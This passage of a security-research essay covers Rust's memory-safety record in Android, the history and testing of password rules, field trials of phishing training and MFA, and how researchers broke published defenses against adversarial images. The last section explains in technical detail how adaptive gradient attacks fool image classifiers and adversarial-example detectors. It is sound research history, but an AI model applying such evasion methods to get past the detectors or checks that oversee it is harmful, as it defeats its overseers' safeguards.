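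Sources also disagree about the flaw's severity. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* reported that the flaw could crash a system but not let anyone take it over, and that the project announced it alongside more than 150 flaws in C code. But OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) rates it 7.8 out of 10, with a high impact on the secrecy and integrity of data. The higher number of C flaws is weak evidence for Rust, because almost all of the kernel is written in C.

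Reporting habits tend to make Rust look worse. Kobzol (2026) complains in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that people compare CVE counts without noticing that the two communities treat potential memory flaws differently. Rust developers consider a library faulty if safe code could misuse it in a way that corrupts memory, even if no program does so, whereas C developers usually blame whoever misused the library.

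Given all this, an advantage of at least a hundredfold looks likely for Android's new code, but the evidence for a thousandfold advantage is much weaker.

### Data and breaks from 2026

Google's monthly bulletins for 2026 give total vulnerabilities but no comparable figure for the share that are memory-safety flaws. The November bulletin listed 216 vulnerabilities, 23 of them critical, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026). One of them, a buffer overflow in a C++ file, could let an attacker run code on a phone without the user doing anything. The bulletin listed more flaws than the roughly 150 that Google's figures imply for all of 2024, but the two totals may not cover the same code because bulletins include flaws in chip makers' components.

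AI is also changing which flaws people find. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that, in a Google analysis, the flaws AI discovered were more likely to let attackers run code remotely. The share of Android vulnerabilities in 2026 that are memory-safety flaws might therefore reflect new search methods as much as any change in Android.

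In the fall of 2026, researchers reported flaws in Rust itself. An October 13 entry in the Rust project's issue tracker described an 11-year-old flaw in the compiler that lets safe code read freed memory. In November, Microsoft's FORGE Lab published several memory flaws it had found in Rust's standard library with an AI-powered scanner. Some allowed programs written entirely in safe Rust to misuse memory. In *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, Bae (2026) traced them to unsafe code that wrongly relied on things such as the operating system or a user-supplied function.

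In December, Anthropic researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is safe, and the model found dozens of counterexamples (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). The compiler had wrongly accepted one of them, a five-line program that reads freed memory, for more than seven years.

Five lines of code are enough to refute the claim that safe Rust can never misuse memory, because it is a claim about the worst case. The danger to phones is much smaller than that suggests. The Rust project says in a note that exploiting the 11-year-old bug takes deliberately malicious source code, according to *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026). Someone attacking a phone usually sends it a message or an image and does not get to write the Rust program that reads it. Flaws in the standard library could matter more, because ordinary programs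 rely on it.

### Did attack research delay the change?

Memory-safe languages are much older than Android's use of Rust. Java appeared in 1995, and researchers published Cyclone and CCured in the early 2000s. Other researchers later broke one mitigation after another, although languages that prevented the whole class of memory-safety flaws already existed. This looks like good evidence that the prestige of attacks held back defense.

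Szekeres and colleagues described "a vast number of potential solutions", most of which went unused because they were too slow or incompatible with existing software. Languages such as Python and C# rely on garbage collection, an automatic cleanup of unused memory that can pause a program at bad moments. TechSpot notes that a phone's modem cannot tolerate such delays. Rust avoids them because its compiler determines in advance when to free memory. Fewer papers on bypasses would have sped up the development of such a language only if the researchers had worked on programming languages instead, which takes different skills.

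Breakers also supplied the evidence for the change. Google says memory errors typically cause 70 percent of vulnerabilities across the industry. Calculating that figure required years of finding, reporting and classifying flaws. Google also says it changed its approach because memory vulnerabilities were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage, and much of that expense came from responding to reports. The bypasses helped show that more mitigations would not solve the problem.

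The 70 percent figure covers only the flaws people found. Researchers have good reason to look for memory errors, which are powerful, and they often find them by feeding a program unusual inputs until it crashes. Other kinds of flaw often cause no crash, so they are probably underrepresented. Android's decision was still reasonable, because memory flaws tend to be more severe than others and attackers are more likely to exploit them.

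Ordinary bug reports probably contributed more to this decision than ingenious bypasses did, because many reports had to be classified to establish the share. But the reports were not enough by themselves. Ranum was already complaining about the persistence of buffer overruns in 2000, 19 years before Android changed course. Each new flaw during that time made C and C++ more expensive to keep, but companies also needed a replacement that was fast enough.

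### What Rust leaves open

Rust does not prevent most *logic errors*, in which a program handles memory correctly but breaks a rule about how it should behave. The online shop's login form, which pastes the name into the query, would be just as vulnerable if it were written in Rust. Logic errors are also hard to find because they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The company tested four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest worked best. In one, the model just reads the code looking for mistakes. In another, it tries to prove the program correct, and each point where the proof fails may be a bug.

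Old code is the other large gap. Sarnacki describes one possible remedy, Fil-C, which compiles existing C and C++ programs so that they stop when they try to use memory they shouldn't. Fil-C revives the idea behind SoftBound and extends it to use-after-free errors. It relies on garbage collection, which could keep it out of software with the tightest timing requirements.

Moving even a small part of an old system to Rust takes work, as Google found with the modem in its Pixel 10 phone. Modems are attractive targets, and Project Zero had shown that it could take over Pixel modems from the internet. Google replaced only the code that reads replies from DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The new code took up 371 kilobytes and brought in more than 30 other Rust packages, according to Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband*. At first, the code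 also made the modem slower and less power-efficient, because general-purpose Rust versions of two basic memory functions had accidentally replaced the modem's optimized ones.

Google fixed that with a one-line script, but the modem still contains tens of megabytes of code, most of it in memory-unsafe languages. TechSpot considers a complete rewrite unrealistic in the near term because modem makers have built up this code over decades and keep much of it secret.

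## Password rules and the search for a science of defense

For decades, many organizations made users mix letters, digits and symbols and choose a new password every few months, with almost no evidence that this kept attackers out. Organizations have rarely checked their password rules the way Google could check Rust, by counting Android's memory errors before and after adopting it. Critics of academic security often cite these rules as a sign that the field lacks a science of defense, meaning a reliable way to find out which protections work.

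### How the rules spread

The rule about mixing types of characters goes back to Robert Morris and Ken Thompson, who found in the late 1970s that many people used English words as passwords. They recommended adding upper-case letters, digits and special characters, and assumed that people would then choose strings that looked random.

They also recommended storing each password only as a salted hash. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from a password but hard to turn back into one. The salt is a random string added to the password before hashing, so two people with the same password have different hashes. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, point out that this made the first recommendation hard to check, because administrators could no longer see which passwords users chose. Many users met the rules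 with predictable passwords such as `Pa$$w0rd`. For about thirty years, few researchers tested the original assumption, while organizations worked hard to make people follow the rules.

Regular expiry has a similar history. The US Department of Defense published a guideline on managing passwords in 1985, and expiry became standard practice. The reasoning was that changing a password would lock out an attacker who had stolen it. This is true only if the attacker can't guess the new password from the old one.

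### Testing expiry

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) ran the first large test in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. Their university, the University of North Carolina, made people change their passwords every three months, and it gave the researchers 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts. They cracked as many as they could, which gave them a usable old password for 7,752 accounts. They then measured how easily someone who knew an old password could find a later one.

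They assumed that people make small edits to the old password, so their program tried such edits, up to three in a row. The most successful edit was changing a `1` to a `2`. Others included doubling an exclamation mark and moving the digits to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to train the program on which edits to try first, and tested it on the rest.

An attacker who has stolen the hash of the later password can check guesses offline, as fast as a computer can calculate them. Offline, the program found the password for 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. On a live login page, where a few wrong guesses may lock the account, it could break 17 percent of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. People who had edited an old password before tended to do it again, and the program's offline success rate for them was 63 percent.

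These results don't show that expiry is useless, since most of the later passwords were not cracked. The figures also cover only accounts where the researchers could crack at least one password. People with stronger passwords might change them more thoroughly, although within the sample the success rate did not fall steadily as passwords got stronger. The researchers also had no comparison group whose passwords never expired, so they could not test whether expiry makes people choose weaker passwords. They still concluded that it might be best to abolish expiry, and perhaps require much stronger passwords instead.

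The study was a kind of attack research, since its main result was a way to defeat a protection. Attacks usually lead defenders to add defenses, but this one gave them a reason to drop a rule that annoyed millions of people.

### Which sites have strict rules

If organizations chose their password rules according to risk, the sites with the most to lose would have the strictest ones. In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) checked this for 75 American websites. They measured the strictness of a rule as *N* × log₂ *C*, where *N* is the minimum length and *C* is the size of the smallest character set the site accepts. A site that accepts six-digit passwords scores 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits, while one that requires eight characters with upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits scores 47.6 bits.

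Amazon, Facebook and PayPal allowed relatively weak passwords, although they were among the largest and most attacked sites. The US government's job site, USAJobs, required a password strength of more than 52 bits. If people chose passwords at random, the weakest ones allowed on USAJobs would take billions of times as many guesses as the weakest on Amazon. Stricter rules were not associated with a site's size, the value of what it protected or how often it was attacked. Sites had looser rules if they sold advertising, bought advertising or had competitors that users could switch to. Florêncio and Herley concluded that strict sites could annoy their users without losing money, and did not need more security than other sites.

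Large sites could manage with weak passwords because they had other protections, such as locking an account after several wrong guesses. An attacker can get around the lock by trying one guess on each of many accounts, but this requires a long list of usernames and doesn't let the attacker choose whose account to break into. Strong passwords matter more when someone steals the file of password hashes, and sites can slow the guessing by using a hash that takes longer to compute.

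The measure of strictness is crude. `Pa$$w0rd` meets a rule rated at 52 bits and `hwlbzu` only one rated at 28, although the second is probably much harder to guess. Government sites and universities may also have been following official guidelines, which would explain their strictness without reference to competition. But the main result held up when Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer repeated the study in 2016 with 70 of the American sites and 67 German ones (*A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild*, 2017).

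| Type of site | US, 2010 (bits) | US, 2016 (bits) | Germany, 2016 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited | 19.9 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Banks | 31.0 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Universities | 41.7 | 47.6 | 30.8 |
| Government | 47.6 | 52.7 | 47.6 |
| All sites | 35.7 | 41.4 | 26.6 |

None of the six security-related features examined predicted strictness in any of the three samples. The only feature that predicted it in all three was whether users had a choice of sites. German banks had the loosest rules, which makes it hard to argue that protecting money requires strict ones. Between 2010 and 2016, 37 of the American sites tightened their rules and only eight loosened them.

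Florêncio and Herley explain why a site learns little about password rules from its own experience. A rule that is too weak may lead to break-ins, but a site with no break-ins can't tell whether its rule is about right or far too strict. Changing the rule to find out is impractical for a site with many users. Even after a break-in, the site may not know whether the attacker guessed the password or stole it with a fake login page, which works just as well on complex passwords.

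### NIST reverses its advice

NIST's first guideline on electronic authentication, from 2004, helped spread the composition rules. It gave passwords extra points for passing a dictionary check and for mixing character types, but was based on little data about real passwords. Its lead author, Bill Burr, told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he regretted much of the advice.

By then researchers had better data. Mayer and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers created passwords under different rules. Passwords that only had to be at least 16 characters long were harder to guess and easier to use than passwords that had to have at least eight characters and include all four character types. Joseph Bonneau had also analyzed anonymized data on the passwords of 70 million Yahoo users, and Matt Weir and colleagues had shown that scoring like NIST's poorly predicted how well passwords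 resist guessing.

In 2017 NIST wrote in new guidelines that organizations should not require users to mix types of characters or change their passwords regularly. Instead, organizations should reject passwords on lists of common and leaked ones, and require a change when there is evidence of theft. In the 2025 revision, NIST changed "should not" to "shall not" for both rules. It also required at least 15 characters when a password is used alone, and at least eight when the user must also pass a second check.

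Despite new guidelines, some websites still require too little of passwords or impose the wrong rules. Earlier studies had checked at most 150 sites by hand, so Alroomi and Li (2023), in *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, built a tool to work out sites' rules automatically. According to Slashdot's *Why Do So Many Sites Have Bad Password Policies?*, they found that three out of four of the most popular sites fell short of minimum standards and 12 percent had no length requirement.

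### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley argued that no observation can show that a password is secure, so the claim that a password must contain a digit to be secure cannot be refuted. Refuting it would require showing that some password without a digit is secure. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a security officer who believed in the rule could still say that he had been lucky.

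Herley's argument depends on the difference between sufficient and necessary protections. A single successful attack refutes the claim that a protection is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that one is necessary, because that would require an example of something secure without it. New attacks therefore give people reasons to add protections, but nothing gives them a conclusive reason to remove one, so the list grows over time and any mistakes stay on it.

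The weaker claim that digits improve security can't be tested either. If hijackers take over accounts equally often whether or not the passwords contain digits, the officer can compare the digit to a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. The officer can also say that attackers haven't yet needed to guess passwords, or that the sample was too small. Defining a secure password as one that survives 10¹⁴ guesses makes the claim testable, but only by ignoring whether any attacker will make that many guesses.

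The rules become harder to follow as the list grows. Suppose someone has 100 accounts and follows the advice to use a different random 40-bit password for each. They must remember 4,000 bits for the passwords and log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, for which password belongs to which account. Remembering these 4,525 bits is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of π. Each rule makes sense against a particular attack, but nobody can follow all of them, and claiming that every rule is necessary doesn't help anyone decide which to drop. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts that found great variation in how important they considered different pieces of advice.

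Even simple questions can stay unsettled. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley (2016) recalled a dispute over whether websites should hide passwords behind dots as users type them. In June 2009 Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop hiding them. After a week of angry argument online, he wrote: "So was I wrong? Maybe. Okay, probably."

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a protection should make a visible difference. The expiry study did this with the claim that a forced change will lock out an attacker who knows the old password, which could be tested and found false. The same approach helped to remove the rules from NIST's guidelines. Researchers showed that the rules did a poor job of what their supporters said they were for, and this was enough for a practical decision without proof that complex or frequently changed passwords were unnecessary for security.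 The decision came nearly forty years after Morris and Thompson's advice.

### The argument over a science of security

Passwords are one example in a wider dispute. In *Science of Security* (2018), van Oorschot traces the push for a more scientific field to a program the NSA sponsored in 2008 and a 2010 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, wanted researchers to develop laws that predict the consequences of design choices. According to *Guarantees in Security* (2024), he thought such laws should hold across technologies and attacks and help people discover new defenses.

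Herley and van Oorschot doubted that searching for laws like those of physics would get far. They reviewed work labeled "science of security" and found that it was not noticeably more scientific than other security research. They also complained that researchers treat a proof about a mathematical model as a guarantee about a real system. In one case, researchers attacked a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that others had proved secure. The proof had not considered the different ways real software reports errors.

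In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot also complained that researchers rarely compare the experience of people who follow security advice with that of people who don't. They knew of no trial showing better outcomes for people who followed password rules, heeded browser warnings or looked out for suspicious links. Researchers often counted a warning as effective if people obeyed it, without checking whether obeying it prevented any harm.

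They also criticized attack papers. Like Basin and Capkun, they thought that people learn little from a break if they already expected the system to fail. Showing that someone can exploit a side effect of a processor doesn't establish whether protection is worthwhile for all users, some users or nobody. Many attack papers imply that defenders should act without answering this question.

Some researchers reply that security can't follow the methods of other sciences because attackers adapt, technology changes quickly and there may be no lasting laws to find. Herley and van Oorschot answer that other sciences face similar obstacles, since biologists study evolving pathogens and astronomers can't experiment on stars. According to Le Pochat and Joosen (2023), in *Analyzing Cyber Security Research Practices through a Meta-Research Framework*, Jonathan Spring and colleagues object instead that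 the supposed obstacles rest on an outdated view of science and that security researchers already practice good science.

Le Pochat and Joosen surveyed studies that examine how security researchers work. They found many papers on sound methods, in areas from malware to machine learning, and growing efforts to share data and code. But preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before running a study, was nearly nonexistent. Thomas Groß had also found signs of publication bias in user studies, where small studies that found no significant effect went unpublished. If that is common, the published record makes some defenses look better than they are. Much of the field is already empirical, as Spring and colleagues say, but these gaps are largest in the studies that would tell people which protections to use.

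### Trials and field data

Researchers can measure how often people with and without a protection are harmed, even if they never observe perfect security. The main difficulty is that the harms are rare. Suppose hijackers take over one account in 1,000 each year and a protection halves that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If hijackers took over one account in a million, the trial would need about 47 million in each group.

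Researchers at UC San Diego Health got around this by sending fake phishing emails, which many people fall for. Phishing is an attempt to trick someone into revealing a password or opening something harmful. Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues reported the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to one of several kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten simulated campaigns over eight months. Employees in the training groups saw a lesson whenever they fell for a fake email.

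On average, trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked a link about updating an Outlook password, but about 31 percent clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson. The trial also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the annual security course and whether they fell for an email, but the timing of that course was not randomized.

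The result applies to training as one hospital system delivered it, and it measures clicks on fake emails rather than break-ins. It is still the kind of evidence that Herley and van Oorschot found missing, because it can count against a protection. An organization that pays for such training can now weigh the small benefit against the time its employees spend on it.

Studies of multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone, have by contrast found a large benefit. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent overall, and by 98.6 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The accounts were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from more careful customers turning the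 protection on, but that is unlikely to explain a reduction this large.

Google reported in 2019 that a code sent by text message stopped all automated attacks in its data, 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted attacks. Physical security keys stopped every attack of all three kinds. A researcher could truthfully describe text-message codes as broken in an attack paper, because an attacker can trick a user into passing on the code or persuade a phone company to transfer the number. A user who therefore stopped using the codes without switching to something better would be much less safe.

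Without a trial, simply comparing businesses that have a protection with those that don't can make a good protection look harmful. Suppose 1,000 banks and 1,000 bakeries can buy a protection that halves the risk of a break-in. It lowers a bank's yearly risk from 20 to 10 percent and a bakery's from 2 to 1 percent. Because banks face more attacks, 800 banks and 200 bakeries buy it. The 1,000 businesses with the protection suffer 82 break-ins that year, and the 1,000 without it suffer 56.

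Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme found this problem in real studies when they reviewed the evidence on cyber losses and protections in *Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021). Simple comparisons linked more spending on security, and even installing updates, with more break-ins. When researchers accounted for how attractive and exposed each organization was, better security helped explain who avoided break-ins, especially in studies that measured security in several ways. The review supports the idea of a science of defense, but it also means that researchers need data on who was under attack as well as a table of incidents.

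### Prestige or missing data

Some evidence suggests that respect for breaking systems helps explain why such studies are rare. Le Pochat and Joosen describe interviews in which novelty was the only standard for judging papers that reviewers for leading security conferences shared. Testing a forty-year-old password rule is useful but not obviously novel. Le Pochat and Joosen also report a belief among researchers that conferences accept attack papers more readily. This would fit the surplus of attack papers in AI security, though a belief is weaker evidence than acceptance rates. At a panel in 2016, one speaker compared security to medicine and complained that publishing attacks does little to "help make the patient better".

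But leading conferences have accepted good studies of defenses when researchers had the data. The expiry study appeared at CCS and the phishing trial at IEEE S&P. The Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security gave Florêncio and Herley its best paper award. Getting access to data was harder. The North Carolina researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements and keep the hashes on two specially prepared computers. The phishing trial needed a hospital system willing to deceive its own staff, and only companies like Microsoft and Google can compare millions of accounts. Organizations that suffer break-ins have legal and commercial reasons to keep the details secret.

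Missing incident data can't explain everything. Even in 1980, researchers could have asked volunteers to create passwords under different rules, without any data on break-ins. Another possible reason, which Herley and van Oorschot cite, is that many security researchers trained in computer science or mathematics and learned little about experiments. One workshop spent three years asking authors to state their hypotheses. The effort was "almost completely without effect", because enforcing the request would have meant rejecting too many papers to hold the workshop.

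Of these causes, lack of data probably matters most for studies of real harm. Rejecting attack papers would not give researchers access to a bank's incident records. For studies that are easier to run, such as experiments on password rules, the field's habits and training are a better explanation. Conferences could change those by accepting careful tests of old defenses, including tests that find no benefit.

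## Broken defenses against adversarial examples, 2016 to 2020

The images used to test defenses for image classifiers are public, many designers share their code, and anyone with a suitable computer can measure how often a defense fails. Between 2016 and 2020, a few researchers used this openness to break dozens of published defenses. One approach, adversarial training, held up, but the best model built with it still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images.

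### Finding an adversarial image

Researchers tested most of these defenses on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, so a computer stores it as 3,072 numbers.

In the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each color value in a photograph by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 100, for instance, can become anything from 92 to 108. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person.

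The attacker uses the same mathematics that trained the classifier to decide how to change the photograph. Training relies on a *loss*, a number that is high when the classifier gives wrong answers. A program computes the *gradient* of the loss, which shows how a small change in each of the classifier's internal weights would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the photograph's pixel values, and adjusts those to raise the loss.

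A linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total score is above zero. The numbers run from 0 to 1, so the limit on each change is 8/255. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and some are negative. The attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one, each by the full amount. The score falls by

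8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

The cat image's score falls from 0.5 to −0.46, and the classifier mislabels it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear classifiers. The paper introduced the *fast gradient sign method*, which alters an image *x* with correct label *y* in a single step:

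*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *L* is the loss, ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient with respect to the image, and ε is the limit. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. But the linear explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

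Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The most common is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which starts from a random point within the limit. It then takes a step that raises the loss, moves any pixel value past the limit back to it, and repeats this dozens or hundreds of times. Researchers run PGD on every test image and report the *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly.

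### How an attack can fail on a fragile model

PGD is a fair test only if the gradient shows how to change the image to lower the score. Suppose the designers of the linear cat classifier add a last step that rounds the score to the nearest thousandth. As the image changes, the rounded score stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD has no direction to move in, so it leaves the cat's score near 0.5 and fails to find an adversarial image. The classifier now appears perfectly robust, but the rounding has only made the adversarial image harder to find. The altered cat from before still scores −0.46.

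*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example and describes two ways around it. The attacker can estimate the slope by trying changes large enough to move the rounded score, or can leave out the rounding while working out the attack.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem *obfuscated gradients* and developed a way for attackers to overcome each of its main causes. Some defenses contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs that step as usual but replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Other defenses change the image randomly, so a gradient computed for one random change can mislead the attacker about the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random changes. Still other defenses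 run the image through a long loop of calculations, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the loop.

They also listed signs that a defense may have this problem. One is that an attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can. Another is that accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit, since the attacker could then replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. They meant the list to catch mistakes, but some researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that a clean result isn't proof, because the signs don't cover every case.

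### Distillation and detectors

One early defense, *defensive distillation*, trained a second network on the probabilities that a first network gave for each class. It reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

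The same month, Carlini and Wagner, who had already broken Microsoft's BlueHat Prize winner, kBouncer, showed that distillation did not protect networks from adversarial examples. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they slightly modified a standard attack and made distilled networks give a wrong label of the attacker's choice for 96.4 percent of images, changing 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. In August, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded every time.

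Distillation had worked much like the rounding step. A network ends by turning its scores into probabilities, and distillation made those scores much larger. Suppose there are two classes and the right one leads by 5 points. The wrong one gets a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent, which leaves a small but usable gradient. If every score is 100 times larger, the lead is 500 points and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer's usual number format stores as zero. The gradient becomes zero too, although the ranking of the classes hasn't changed. Carlini and Wagner's main modification was to shrink the scores again.

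Because adversarial images were so hard to classify correctly, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

Several designers had tested their defenses against weak attacks. A detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99 percent of the images that simple attacks produced. Carlini and Wagner tried it against their own stronger attack, which was not designed to avoid detection. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81 percent of the attack images and wrongly rejected 28 percent of ordinary ones. They then fooled the classifier and the detector at the same time with an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the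 particular defense.

Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the images' borders, which are almost always blank in MNIST. Existing attacks left faint marks there, but a new attack could avoid doing so. The difference did not exist in CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

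Testing a defense properly was hard even for experts. One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed. The detector still caught 60 percent of their images and would have looked fairly good if they had stopped there. They then worked out that their loss function was badly suited to gradient descent, and a different approach succeeded.

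*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that combining several weak defenses did not help much either, even with detectors that seemed to complement each other. Each added protection against memory errors gave attackers another problem to solve, whereas an attacker with the gradient of a whole machine learning system can look for one image that fools every layer at once.

### Nine defenses at ICLR 2018

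In February 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported on nine defenses that the AI conference ICLR had accepted for its meeting that spring. The papers offered no proofs but argued that the defenses were robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. For four of the seven, Athalye and colleagues give accuracy figures from both before and after:

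| Defense | What it does | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each number into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, in a model trained on adversarial images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
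| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns the value 0.66 into 1111110000. As the value rises, the digits jump from zero to one, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow. The designers had built a special attack to handle this, but it was too weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. One warning sign was already in the designers' own results, where adversarial images made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67 percent, while the special attack, with full access to the model, reduced it only to 80 percent.

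"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defense, considered a stronger attack covering more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random choices was enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either one below what its designers had reported. The stronger one kept 47 percent accuracy at the usual limit on perturbation size.

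### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Designers responded by testing their defenses more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses that designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The group picked thirteen recent defenses from leading AI conferences to see whether the new tests were good enough. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample. They found a way around every one. Six of the results are:

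| Defense | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (smaller limit) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% |

Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers. Breaking it mostly required running PGD for longer than the original evaluation, which used only ten steps. Making each step three times as long reduced accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Accuracy fell to 20 percent with 50 steps and to 10 percent with 250. Three attempts per image reduced it to 7 percent, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

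The adversarially trained detectors were harder to break. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected the defense to hold. But the loss in the designers' own adaptive attack rewarded raising the score of the leading wrong class, even if the right class's score rose just as much and the prediction did not change. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time cut accuracy from 55 percent to 37 percent, below the accuracy that adversarial training achieved by itself.

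Some defenses kept some accuracy under attack, but usually because of the underlying model. A model using mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, scored 43.9 percent, compared with 42.5 percent without it. The k-winners-take-all defense did harm because it deliberately scrambled the gradient, which ruined the model's adversarial training.

None of these attacks needed a new technique. The defenses' designers had often reused an adaptive attack built for an older defense without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses before publishing. Twelve groups replied, and all twelve confirmed the results.

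### AutoAttack

Designing an adaptive attack by hand takes skill and time, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced *AutoAttack*, a standard test that anyone can run. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by 100, so it avoids the effect that made distillation look strong. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth tries random changes to the image and uses no gradient.

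Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, not counting defenses that use randomness. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The largest drop, from 64.25 percent to zero, was for a handwritten-digit classifier. The best-known adversarially trained model fell only from 47 to 44 percent. Several defenses that had been reported as more robust than that model were in fact less robust, including one that dropped from 68.7 to 36.5 percent.

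Later in 2020 Croce, Hein and others launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well they withstand AutoAttack. AutoAttack was still the standard test in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

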